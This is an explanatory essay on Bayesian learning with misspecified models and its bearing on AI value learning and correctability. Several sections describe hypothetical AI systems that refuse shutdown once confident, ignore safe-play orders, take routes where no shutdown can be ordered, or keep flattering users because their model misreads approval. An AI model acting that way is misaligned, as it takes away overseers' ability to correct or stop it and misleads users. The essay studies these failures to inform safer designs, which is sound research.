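Mixing helps Ada because a fair coin and a biased one tend to produce different tosses. Cisewski and colleagues also describe two hypotheses that no finite number of tosses can distinguish. The limiting share of heads is 10% under one and 90% under the other, yet both give every sequence of n tosses probability 2⁻ⁿ, as a fair coin would. An observer who starts with probability one half on each hypothesis therefore stays at one half, however many tosses they see.

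In a more ordinary example from Belot, someone hears only the results of a series of coin tosses and has to say which way the coin is biased and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. She will learn the bias but never the denomination. Statisticians call the denomination nonidentifiable, and Belot grants that Bayesians do not overestimate their chances of learning it. The convergence theorem and Nielsen and Stewart's law both cover only hypotheses that the observations would eventually settle.

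A person's values can be like the denomination of the coin. Suppose someone comes into the kitchen every morning and takes the nearer of two cups. The nearer cup always holds tea and the farther one coffee. One explanation is that she likes tea, and another is that she takes whatever is nearest because she wants her drink quickly. Allowing for a slip one time in twenty, the two explanations give these probabilities of her taking the tea:

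| Arrangement | Likes tea | Takes what is nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Tea nearer | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Coffee nearer | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Two robots watch her. The tea robot starts with odds of 4:1 in favour of "likes tea", and the nearness robot with odds of 1:4. As Gong and colleagues recall, Bayes' rule for a pair of hypotheses takes a simple form:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

While the tea is nearer, the likelihood ratio is 1 whether she takes the tea (0.95/0.95) or slips (0.05/0.05), so after a thousand mornings the robots' odds are still 4:1 and 1:4. If each robot gave the other's probability a weight of 0.1, their probabilities for "likes tea" would move from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.74 and 0.26, and then stay there.

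This is consistent with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. As long as the tea stays nearer, the robots' forecasts of her behaviour are identical from the first day, so their total variation distance is zero. Then one morning somebody leaves the coffee nearer, and she asks for a drink. If the right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, the tea robot expects 0.8 from bringing tea and 0.2 from bringing coffee, so it brings tea. The nearness robot expects the reverse, so it brings coffee.

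The bottom row of the table shows which data would separate the hypotheses. If the coffee is nearer and she reaches past it for the tea, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19. The tea robot's odds go to 76:1 and the nearness robot's to 19:4. A second such morning takes the nearness robot to about 90:1, and the two robots then agree for practical purposes. If she takes the coffee on that first morning instead, the odds fall to 4:19 and 1:76. Watching her order in a café, where every drink is equally close, would also help. Her situation has to vary in a way that makes the hypotheses predict different things. If the cups are always kept in the same places, that may never happen unless a robot moves them itself.

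No rearrangement can settle some disagreements about value, because a change in the account of how she acts on her rewards can cancel a change in the reward function in every situation. Reversing the signs of β and the rewards was an extreme case, but multiplying β by a positive number and dividing the rewards by it has the same effect. Suppose tea is worth 2 more to her than coffee and β is 1. She then chooses tea with probability 0.88. The probability is the same if tea is worth only 1 more and β is 2, and if all her other rewards are also halved, the probabilities for every other choice stay the same too. We therefore can't tell from her choices whether she cares a good deal and chooses carelessly, or cares half as much and chooses with more care.

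The difference can still affect what a robot should do. Suppose one cup of tea is left, and her flatmate would gain 1.5 from having it instead of coffee. The robot should give the tea to her if her own gain would be 2, but to her flatmate if it would be 1.

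## Why a posterior grows confident when every hypothesis is false

The two robots in the kitchen could never settle their disagreement, because both explanations fitted the woman's behaviour equally well. Usually one explanation fits better than the others, and a Bayesian agent that sees enough data will become almost certain of it, even when every explanation in its hypothesis class is false.

Suppose a woman rides to work in a driverless taxi and tells it each morning whether to take the fast road or the slow one. She is afraid of skidding, so she chooses the fast road on dry days and the slow one on icy days. Over 100 days, half of them dry and half icy, she chooses the fast road 50 times. The taxi's hypothesis class contains only two hypotheses, which start with equal probability, and under both of them her choice doesn't depend on the weather. She chooses the fast road 30% of the time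 under the hypothesis that she cares little about speed, and 60% of the time under the hypothesis that she cares a lot.

Each fast-road day multiplies the odds in favour of "cares a lot" by 0.6/0.3 = 2, and each slow-road day multiplies them by 0.4/0.7 = 4/7. One day of each multiplies the odds by 8/7, so after 50 days of each they are (8/7)⁵⁰, or about 794 to 1. After 100 days of each they are about 630,000 to 1.

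By the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, someone who chooses the fast road 60% of the time values it 0.41 more than the slow one, and someone who chooses it 30% of the time values it 0.85 less. At even odds between the two, the taxi would recommend the slow road. At 794 to 1 it recommends the fast road, even on icy mornings, and it would take eleven slow-road days in a row to change the recommendation back.

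These odds compare the two hypotheses only with each other. "Cares a lot" gave the 100 days of choices a probability of about 10⁻³¹. A hypothesis that she avoids ice but makes a mistake one day in twenty would have given them a probability of about 0.006. The taxi's conclusion also depends on the climate. If only 40 of the 100 days had been dry, the same fear would have produced odds of about 350 to 1 for "cares little".

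### Convergence to the nearest hypothesis

Let p be the distribution that really produces the observations, and let q and r be two hypotheses. After n observations,

ln(odds of q against r) = ln(prior odds) + Σ ln [q(xᵢ) / r(xᵢ)]

If the observations are independent draws from p, the average term in the sum approaches KL(p‖r) − KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) is the KL divergence of the truth from q. The log-odds therefore grow in proportion to the number of observations, and the odds grow exponentially. In the taxi example, the divergence of a 50% rate is 0.020 nats per day from the 60% hypothesis and 0.087 from the 30% hypothesis. The gap of 0.0668 adds up to 6.68 nats over 100 days, which multiplies the odds in favor of the 60% hypothesis by about 794.

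The posterior's growing confidence depends only on the gap between the two divergences. If they had been 5.020 and 5.087, the taxi would have become just as confident, just as quickly, in a far worse hypothesis.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that with enough data the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the least KL divergence from the truth, whether or not the truth is among them. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give a version in which the posterior probability of any closed set of worse hypotheses shrinks exponentially. The exponent depends on how much worse the best member of that set is than the best hypothesis overall.

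Their conditions are that the set of parameters is closed and bounded, that the likelihoods vary continuously with the parameter and never differ too much from the true probabilities, and that the prior density stays above some positive number. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the theory to models with infinitely many parameters. Outside such conditions, the posterior can fail to concentrate on the hypothesis nearest the truth.

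The "nearest" hypothesis is the one that predicts best, which may not be the one with the closest number, even for a coin. If the true rate of heads is 10% and the class contains only 1% and 20%, the posterior goes to 20%, even though 1% is closer to 10%, because heads turn up far too often for a 1% coin. The word is even more misleading in value inference. Of the taxi's two hypotheses, the one it favours better predicts how often she takes the fast road, but it leads to the wrong advice on every icy morning.

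Two false hypotheses can also be equally close to the truth. Esponda and Pouzo consider a fair coin and a hypothesis class that contains only two probabilities of heads, 25% and 75%. Each head multiplies the odds for 75% by three, and each tail divides them by three, so the log-odds follow a random walk with no drift. After 100 tosses, a surplus of ten heads or ten tails is typical, and it produces odds of about 59,000 to 1 for one of the two false hypotheses. Later tosses will eventually reverse these odds, and the reversals will continue forever.

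The blog post *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) gives a neater case. The data come from an even mixture of two bell curves, centred on −1 and +1. The learner assumes that all the data come from one of the curves, and initially gives each a probability of one half, so its forecast for the first observation matches the true distribution exactly. As the data accumulate, it comes to spend most of its time nearly certain of one curve or the other, and its forecasts get worse.

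### The width of the posterior is wrong too

With a continuous range of hypotheses, the posterior usually narrows to a bell curve around the best-fitting parameter value. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) show in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that when the model is misspecified, the width of this curve generally doesn't match the error of the estimate, so it can't be relied on as a margin of error.

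The comparison is between the posterior and the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the parameter value that makes the data most probable. Both end up at the value nearest to the truth in KL divergence. After n independent observations, their covariances are approximately

posterior: V⁻¹ / n

estimate, over repeated samples: V⁻¹ S V⁻¹ / n

V is the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum, so it measures how quickly the fit worsens as the parameter moves away from the best value. S is the covariance of the score, which is the slope of one observation's log-likelihood at that value. It measures how much individual observations differ in how they shift the estimate. Statisticians call the second formula the sandwich covariance because S sits between two copies of V⁻¹. If the model is correct, V and S are equal and the sandwich reduces to V⁻¹.

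In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the model fixes the data's standard deviation at 1 when it is really σ, so V is 1 and S is σ². The posterior's 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on each side of the sample mean, but it would need to extend 1.96σ/√n to contain the true mean 95% of the time. If σ is 2, it contains the true mean only 67% of the time, and if σ is 10, only 16%. A larger sample does not change these percentages. If σ is one half, the interval is twice as wide as it needs to be.

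The taxi could make the same mistake. Suppose it now considers every possible rate of fast-road days. The weather comes in ten-day spells, each equally likely to be dry or icy. The taxi treats 100 days as 100 independent pieces of evidence, so its posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.05. But it has seen only ten independent spells, so the standard deviation of its estimate is actually about 0.16. Its 95% interval contains the true long-run rate of 50% only if exactly five of the ten spells are dry, which happens about a quarter of the time.

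*Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (White, Bandy and Portone, 2025) fits a straight line to noisy data from a sine wave. As the number of observations grows from 15 to 50 to 250, the 95% band tightens around a line that looks nothing like the wave. Widening the posterior would leave its centre where it is. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) describes how statisticians can widen it by tempering, which gives the likelihood less weight.

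A person could see the problem by plotting the line against the data. The blog post recommends checking a fitted model's predictions against the observed data in this way, but notes that such checks lie "completely outside the formal apparatus of Bayesian inference". An agent that only applies Bayes' rule therefore never runs them. In the taxi example, a simple table of road against weather would have revealed the mistake within a few weeks.

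### A coin whose owner chooses every result

Berk's theorem assumes that the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. This assumption can fail when the data come from people, who often react to the learner modelling them. The learner can then be certain and wrong in a more harmful way.

Suppose a stranger offers a learner a bet on every toss of a coin. The learner names heads or tails, wins two dollars if right and pays one dollar if wrong. It assumes that the tosses are independent and that the coin has a fixed chance of landing heads, with a uniform prior over that chance from 0 to 1. But the stranger controls how the coin lands and always picks the side the learner did not name.

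The learner bets on whichever side its posterior favours, and on heads when it favours neither. It first bets heads, and the coin lands tails. Tails now looks more likely, so it bets tails, and the coin lands heads. The tosses keep alternating. After 100 tosses the learner has seen 50 heads and 50 tails, and its posterior is centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 0.05. After 10,000 tosses the standard deviation is 0.005. The learner has lost every bet, but it would never choose to leave the game, because it always expects to gain at least 50 cents from the next bet.

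If the coin is fair, the probability of a hundred losses in a row is below 10⁻³⁰. But in every hypothesis the learner considers, the result is independent of the bet, so the losing streak doesn't favour any of them over the others. Allowing for noise doesn't help, because everything the hypotheses can't predict is already modelled as chance. The stranger is playing the contrary strategy from matching pennies, this time for money. A music app would have the same trouble with a teenager who avoids whatever it recommends. If it models her choices as independent draws, it may conclude that she likes two genres equally and keep recommending the wrong one.

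### When the learner's actions decide what it sees

Economists distinguish passive learning, in which the learner's actions don't affect the data, from active learning, in which they do. Even in passive learning, one false certainty can distort the learner's other beliefs. He, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Source Biases*, study a manager who judges employees from several sources of ratings. The manager is certain but wrong about the bias of a familiar source, and judges new sources by comparing them with it.

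Suppose the familiar source marks everyone in a minority group down by one point, and the manager believes it is fair. Suppose also that the employees' real productivity and each source's independent errors all have a variance of 1. By He and colleagues' formula, the manager will conclude that every new, fair source inflates its ratings by half a point, and will underestimate the employees by half a point. Adding more new sources changes neither figure. A machine that is wrongly certain about one kind of human feedback could misread other kinds in a similar way.

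In active learning, a false belief can also prevent the evidence against it from appearing. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of an overconfident worker, whose average output is

(ability + effort) × return

Suppose his true ability is 1 and the true return is 2, but he is certain that his ability is 2. Effort a reduces his payoff by a²/2, so his best effort equals his estimate of the return. He starts with the correct return and an effort of 2, expects an output of 8, and gets 6. Since he does not doubt his ability, he concludes that the return must be 1.5 and cuts his effort to 1.5. Now he expects 5.25 and gets 5, so he lowers his estimate again. If he always gives the latest results the most weight, his effort and his estimate settle at about 1.41. There he expects an output of 4.83 and gets that on average, so he has no reason to change his estimate.

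Esponda and Pouzo call such a resting point a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The action is the best one given the belief, and the belief is the best fit, in KL divergence, to the data that the action produces. They show that a learner's actions can settle only at such an equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) adds that only the outside analyst considers that the model may be wrong. The learner maximises expected payoff under its belief.

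Actions may never settle. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist can charge 2, and sell 34 units on average, or charge 10, and sell 2 units on average. No demand curve it considers fits both averages. While it charges 2, the best-fitting curves make 10 look more profitable. Once it has charged 10 for long enough, the best-fitting curves make 2 look more profitable. It therefore switches between the two prices indefinitely, and in the only equilibrium it charges 10 one time in 36.

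Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the idea to an AI assistant that can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. The assistant assumes that the approval rates for agreement and honesty add up to 100%. Suppose users actually approve of agreement 60% of the time and of honesty 80%. An assistant that always agrees sees 60% approval, infers that honesty would get 40%, and keeps agreeing. An assistant that is always honest sees 80% approval and stays honest. If the assistant could represent the two rates separately and knew both, it would always choose honesty.

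This result depends on the assumption that approval lies on a single scale, which Xu and colleagues chose as a simple representative case. They also tested six families of language models and found honest behaviour only within a narrow range of reward settings.

*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that experimentation can fail to correct a false belief even if the learner's model is correct and the learner knows what information is worth. In the paper's advertising example, a firm chooses a level x at a cost of x²/2 and learns from its sales. Suppose average sales are really 10 + 10x, but the firm believes they are 34 + 4x. It therefore chooses x = 4, expects sales of 50, and gets 50. Its profit is 42, but at x = 10 it would be 60. To find this out, the firm would have to vary x enough to learn the slope.

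When the firm already holds a belief firmly, a small change in x costs it very little but also yields information worth very little. Kaji and colleagues prove that if the firm discounts future profits at all and starts out sure enough of a belief close to this one, it will stay there with probability as close to one as desired. The companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026), covers firms that place no value on information. Sales figures from outside the firm, or changes in x that it did not choose, could move it away from such a belief.

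The taxi faces a similar choice about whether to keep asking the woman which road she wants. Suppose her answer would reveal with certainty which of the taxi's two hypotheses is true. At even odds, the answer would be worth 0.20 that morning, because the taxi would otherwise take the slow road and miss a gain of 0.41 half the time. At 794 to 1, the answer is worth 0.001. If the question annoys her by even 0.01, a taxi that considers only the current trip will stop asking and take the fast road every day. It then receives no more of her choices, so the odds stay at 794 to 1.

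She could still object on icy mornings. The taxi would count each objection as an ordinary slow-road day, which multiplies the odds by 4/7. It would count each dry morning without an objection as a fast-road day, which doubles the odds. If half the mornings are dry, its confidence would grow at the same rate as before.

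## When the true objective is missing from the hypothesis class

The taxi misread the woman's objections because neither of its hypotheses involved ice. While it was unsure, it at least had a reason to ask her, and supporters of value uncertainty hope such reasons will keep machines open to correction. Critics argue that uncertainty protects people only if the true objective is in the hypothesis class.

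### Why deference runs out

The argument accepts the result of the off-switch game and asks how long it lasts:

1. An unsure agent accepts correction because the correction is evidence about the objective.
2. Once the agent has learned all it can, a correction adds nothing, so the agent has no reason to accept one that it expects to lower its score.
3. A capable agent can foresee this. If it expects to work out the objective while running, and then to pursue it better than people would, it already prefers not to be switched off.
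4. If the class contains the true objective and the evidence identifies it, the agent ends up pursuing what people want, so its refusal does little harm.
5. If the class does not contain the true objective, the agent ends up pursuing something else and refuses all the same.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. He illustrates it with an agent that is unsure which of three utility functions, U1, U2 or U3, is the right one, when people's real utility function is V.

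In a made-up example, the agent gives each of three functions a probability of one third. Optimising the right function scores 10 and optimising a wrong one scores 0, so picking one at random has an expected score of about 3.3. A compromise scores 4 whichever function is right. If the agent lets people switch it off, they will pursue their own goals. The agent expects this to score 6, because it believes that what people do depends on which function is right. Being switched off therefore has the highest expected score.

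But the agent can also keep running, try to find out which function is right and then optimise it. If it succeeds with probability p and otherwise falls back on the compromise, its expected value is 10p + 4(1 − p), which is more than 6 whenever p is above one third. This calculation leaves out V. People may be reaching for the switch because all three plans are terrible under V, but the agent can only treat this as evidence about which of its three functions is right.

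Designers could try to make the agent believe that human behaviour carries no information about which function is right. But the agent must then also believe that what people would do after switching it off does not depend on which function is right. A more capable agent could do the same things at least as well itself, so it would have no reason to accept being switched off.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on the dispute, gives a plainer example. An AI is certain that people want paperclips in their favourite colour, but it doesn't know what that colour is. When they try to shut it down, it asks them for the colour, learns that it is red, and fills the universe with red paperclips.

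The post also includes an exchange in which Russell objects that a procedure for finding out people's values is real progress. He compares it to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where it is better to write down a square-root algorithm than to guess the answer. Yudkowsky agrees that a correct rule for learning values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But he says that if the rule learns the wrong thing, the agent still does best by extracting the information from people and acting on it.

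### Is the prior the only thing at fault?

Defenders of value uncertainty reply that Yudkowsky's example gives V a prior probability of zero, which nobody recommends. They argue that if V is one of the three functions and the agent still resists being switched off, either it is right that switching it off would be bad by people's own standards, or it has made a factual mistake, which could happen under almost any design. They therefore blame the prior rather than the agent's uncertainty about values.

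Paul Christiano answers that the critics doubt this fault can be set aside. Most expect that the prior will be wrong or that the available data won't identify people's values. They wanted machines that accept correction so that safety wouldn't depend on solving value learning, and the argument shows that uncertainty doesn't remove that dependence.

Christiano doesn't expect the most extreme failures, since even an agent with a poor prior should be able to tell that people don't want to be killed. He also reports Russell's hope that cognitive science can keep pace with AI, so that the best available prior is always good enough for the AI systems of the time. Christiano finds this plausible mainly as a stopgap, or if AI does much of the cognitive science.

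Both sides accept that the protection depends on the hypothesis class, but they disagree about whether anyone can write down a good enough class.

### Averaging over wrong objectives

Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argues that even including the true objective in the hypothesis class may not be enough. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it when optimised hard. Demski asks why it would be safe to optimise an average of several slightly wrong objectives if it is dangerous to optimise one, since the average is also a slightly wrong objective.

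The usual answer is that averaging makes the agent hedge, so it avoids outcomes that are terrible under any of its hypotheses. Demski considers this incentive weak, because the agent will still accept something terrible under one hypothesis in return for moderate gains under many others.

Suppose every utility function ranges from 0 to 1, and each outcome is scored by its weighted average utility, with weight w on the true function. The best outcome under the true function scores at least w, and an outcome that is worthless under it scores at most 1 − w. If w is above one half, the worthless outcome cannot score highest. If w is 0.4, an outcome that is worthless under the true function but perfect under all the others scores 0.6, which beats an outcome worth 0.55 under every function.

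This is the worst case. Demski expects hypotheses with substantial weight to overlap considerably, because they gained that weight by fitting the same evidence. Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal the essay criticises, replies that the threshold of one half disappears if the true function drops steeply when people lose something important. If the true function assigned −5 to the worthless outcome, its average would be 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 = −1.4, and the agent would avoid it. The designers would need to know about such steep losses and build them into the hypotheses.

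Armstrong agrees that the true objective must be in the class. He would ensure this by defining people's utility function as whatever a specified procedure constructs from their preferences. Demski is not persuaded, partly because people may not have an exact utility function.

If the true objective function is missing from the hypothesis class, the agent gives it zero weight. The agent then protects something people value only to the extent that some function in the class also assigns value to it.

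### A sign error and an off switch

Carey's games show how one mistake in the reward function can defeat an off switch. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and known only to the person. The person orders a risky action or a safe one, and the system then chooses. The reward formula for the risky action is correct in 90% of systems, but in the other 10% a programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus.

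| Action and formula | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky, correct formula (2 − 52θ) | 2 | −50 |
| Risky, faulty formula (2 + 52θ) | 2 | 54 |
| Safe | 1 | 1 |

A working system follows the person's orders because they reveal θ, but a faulty system prefers the risky action whatever the value of θ. The faulty system assumes the person wants what its formula describes, so it treats an order to take the safe action as a mistake that carries no information about θ.

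In 5% of cases the system is faulty and θ is 1. It ignores every order and loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. No play can earn more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever they do, with an expected value of −1.05 even if they never make a mistake.

Carey then adds a shutdown option worth 0, which the person can order after the system has started down the risky path. If the system is free to decline, the −2.5 remains, because a faulty system calculates an expected value of at least 2 for continuing and therefore continues.

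If the programmers hard-code the system to obey a shutdown order, the person can do well by ordering the safe action and then ordering a shutdown if the system takes the risky path anyway. A working system yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0, so the expected value is 0.9.

The fix stops working if the system can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can order a shutdown. A faulty system takes that route, and the expected loss returns. Carey tries two repairs:

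- The programmers can pay the system a large reward for shutting down. Working systems then shut themselves down too, and the game is worth nothing.
- They can pay it exactly what it would have expected from continuing. If the detour costs the system a little, it stays where people can stop it, and the value of 0.9 returns. If the detour brings a small gain, perhaps because the system can reuse parts of the shutdown mechanism, it takes the detour.

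Suppose instead that every system in the game included the right hypothesis, giving the minus sign a probability of 0.9 and the plus sign 0.1. Suppose also that each system assumed people slip in one order out of a hundred, and that half of those slips still give the right order by chance. After a single order to play safe, the system would be over 99% confident that the sign is minus and θ = 1, because the order is very unlikely under every other combination, and it would obey. But its designers would have had to think of the sign error in advance, and then they could have corrected it.

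Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small module that programmers can verify separately, and that it should work even when the prior and the reward function are wrong. The games don't show how likely such errors are, because Carey chose the 10% and the loss of 50 to illustrate the problem.

### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

Carey's faulty system assigns a probability of at most half a percent to being ordered to play safe. A system that receives an order it considered so unlikely could treat it as evidence that something is missing from its model.

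Milli and colleagues simulated robots learning a reward function that is a weighted sum of features. A robot that lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still learned the right values. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features.

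In their check, the robot first follows every order for a period, which lasted ten orders in the experiment. For each order alone, it finds the reward function that makes the order most probable and checks whether that function would recommend the same action. If the robot has the right features, the function nearly always does, since almost any single order is best under some reward function. A robot with missing features more often receives orders that aren't best under any reward function it can represent.

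For example, suppose one option loses a point on both known features, a second leaves them unchanged and a third gains a point on both. No weighting of the features makes the second option the single best, so a person who orders it probably cares about something else. If too many orders fail the test, the robot obeys every order from then on. In the simulations, the check improved the robot's results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were. The check relies on the robot using the single best-fitting reward function, and Milli and colleagues did not know of a similarly simple check for a robot that uses its whole posterior.

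Carey found a case that the check misses. A person repeatedly orders a good action rather than a bad one, but the robot's model treats the two as the same action. The robot predicts every order correctly, so it passes the check, but it performs the bad action each time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

### Robots that notice wasted effort

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues tested the idea with people and a real robot arm in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018). The arm carries a cup, and a person corrects it by pushing on it. Suppose she wants the cup farther from her body, but the robot has no feature for that distance. Her push also happens to lower the arm, so an ordinary learner concludes that she wants the cup closer to the table.

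The robot can notice that this would be a wasteful way to lower a cup. Bobu and colleagues estimate how rational the push looks by comparing it with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / 2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)

Here u is the actual push, u\* is the gentlest equivalent and k is the number of joints, seven for this arm. In a simplified case with made-up units, she pushes the arm away from herself with a force of 4 and downwards with a force of 3. The squared size of her push is 25, while that of the gentlest equivalent, a push straight down, is 9, so β̂ is 7/32, or about 0.22. If she had pushed down with a force of 3 and sideways with only 0.5, β̂ would have been 14.

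The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the push concerned a feature in its model. It then scales its usual update by that probability, so it learns almost nothing from a push that its features explain poorly. To calibrate the conversion, the researchers asked 12 people to correct particular features, then estimated β̂ with and without those features in the robot's model. β̂ was significantly higher when the features were included.

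In the main experiment, 12 participants taught the arm to carry a cup lower or to hold it upright. The researchers compared the new method with one that always learns in full, using some tasks where the robot represented the relevant feature and others where it did not. They showed participants the desired movement first so that they could measure how far the robot's final behaviour was from it.

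The new method left the robot significantly closer to the desired behaviour when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the methods did equally well when it was present (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning, meaning changes to parts of the task that were already right. They did not rate the robot significantly better at understanding them or completing the task, which makes sense, because it still had no way to represent what they were trying to teach.

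*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to people guiding the arm through a whole movement. The robot considered 19 weightings of three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. It combined each weighting with nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. The weightings all had the same overall size so that their β values could be compared.

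When 12 people steered the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred a high β for the correct weighting from ten of the demonstrations. When they steered it away from their own bodies, which the robot did not represent, the robot spread its probability over all the weightings at the lowest values of β. At β = 0, every reward function predicts the same random behaviour, so a demonstration does not change the robot's prior over the weights.

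### False alarms and missed warnings

This signal can mislead. Suppose the taxi estimates β along with the woman's preference, and fixes the difference in value between the two roads at 1. When half the days are icy, she takes the fast road half the time, so the best-fitting β is 0. This is a useful warning, because she always avoids ice. But a woman who chose her road by tossing a coin every morning would produce the same β, and the taxi would not be missing anything about her preference.

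Now suppose that only one day in ten is icy. She takes the fast road 90% of the time, and the best-fitting β rises to ln 9, or about 2.2. She looks like someone who likes speed and chooses fairly reliably. The low β that signalled a problem is gone, but the taxi still takes the fast road on the icy day.

Bobu and colleagues found both problems with real people. Asked to keep the cup close to the table, most participants lowered it gradually. The robot's formula added up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, so the ideal movement was to drop straight to the table and slide along it. The robot represented the right feature, but one person's demonstration could leave no weighting clearly more likely than the others. The robot identified the right weighting only after combining all 12 people's demonstrations.

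In another test, the cup had the same start and end points and participants again kept it away from their bodies, but they were in a different position. Some of their movements also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred from one of these, with high confidence, that the laptop was what mattered. Other participants passed close to the laptop, and their demonstrations brought the robot's confidence back down.

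More varied data therefore helps, but a richer hypothesis class needs more of it. Bobu and colleagues point out that the more hypotheses a robot has, the more likely one of them is to fit any given input. This complicates Milli and colleagues' advice to add features, because a larger class is less likely to lack the true objective but makes its absence harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that a low β cannot show whether the hypothesis class or the Boltzmann model of how people act is at fault.

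A robot that receives the warning must still decide what to do. Milli and colleagues' robot responds by obeying. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone could stop and ask, but that one helping at close quarters might dismiss the correction and carry on. Dismissing a push seems reasonable when the alternative is learning something false about the table. But dismissing an order to shut down leads to the same result as Carey's faulty system. Dismissing corrections would also give people who push clumsily less influence over their robots than people who push efficiently.

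Later work focuses more on what the robot should ask. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give each feature its own β. If someone's demonstrations pass a laptop at widely varying distances, she may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy keeping a cup upright to think about it. The robot compares the variation with simulations in which the feature does or doesn't matter. It then tells her which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. In simulations and in a study with a real robot arm, this recovered people's reward functions better than random questions or passive data collection did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose which pairs of behaviours a person should compare.

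Another approach makes learning robust to false answers. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a robot discard reward functions that conflict with people's comparisons. A single false answer could permanently eliminate the true function, so the robot allows for a certain share of false answers in each batch. The proof that the true function survives assumes that it was in the hypothesis class from the start. The two 2026 methods likewise assume that someone has supplied a list of candidate features. If a user wants a robot arm to move quietly and noise isn't on the list, a robot using either method won't ask about it.

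## When the model linking behaviour to value is wrong

Adding noise to the arm's list of features would let the arm ask about it. But a robot with a complete list can still infer the wrong values, because it has to assume how people's values lead to their behaviour. The robot that mistook its owner's habitual detour for a preference made a wrong assumption of this kind. In a blog post on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans list several things a machine may misunderstand about a person, including their information, their plans and the actions available to them.

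### What the person knows

Suppose someone walks to a café, finds it closed and walks home. A machine that assumes people know every relevant fact can't explain the trip as an attempt to get a drink, so it may conclude that the person likes walking. Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who takes a drug widely known not to work. They may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want a side effect, and each explanation implies a different preference. A machine that assumes perfect memory could infer that someone who keeps forgetting a password wants to reset it.

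A machine can allow for such errors by including people's beliefs in its hypotheses. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one of their examples, a woman takes the long way to a vegetarian café. She might have been heading for a noodle shop that is closed. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she probably thought the shop was open, but it is no evidence about noodles if she knew it was closed. The program can narrow down the combinations of belief and preference, but it needs other evidence to find out what she knew.

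People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of a film service whose user tries many genres before settling on thrillers. Suppose the user is a no-regret learner, meaning that their average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. A service that assumes the user's latest choice is best will then do almost as well as the user. But no method can reliably recover the rest of the reward function, because a user who ends up watching only thrillers never shows how much they prefer thrillers to comedies. If the user instead settles into Boltzmann-rational choices with a known β, the frequencies of those choices reveal the differences in reward.

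### Biases that look like preferences

Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Hyperbolic discounting, a common model of this pattern, divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures how strongly the person favours the present.

Steinhardt and Evans show what happens when a machine's model omits this bias. Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1, and completing the task later brings her a reward R, reduced by a tiny amount for each day of delay. She waits until the last possible day to do it. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day if R were worth the effort, and otherwise would never do it.

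The machine tries to infer R with two different observation models. The "optimal" model assumes that Alice plans perfectly, apart from an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise. After Alice has waited six days, a machine using this model is very confident that R is less than 1, which would mean that she doesn't care about the task. The other model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, and a machine using it never becomes confident of this.

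A discounter who cares about the task may still put it off. Suppose k is 1, R is 2.5, and the reward arrives the day after Alice works. Working today is then worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, but working tomorrow looks better, at −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. She makes the same calculation every morning and puts the task off until the ninth day, when her only alternative to working is to get nothing.

When Alice finally does the work, the optimal model's estimate of R rises sharply, but only to about where it started. A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why. The machine must infer whether Alice cares about the task, and whether she chooses at random or does what is best for her on all but one day in 10,000. The four combinations start out equally probable. After Alice has waited six days, the machine's probability that she doesn't care is about 98%.

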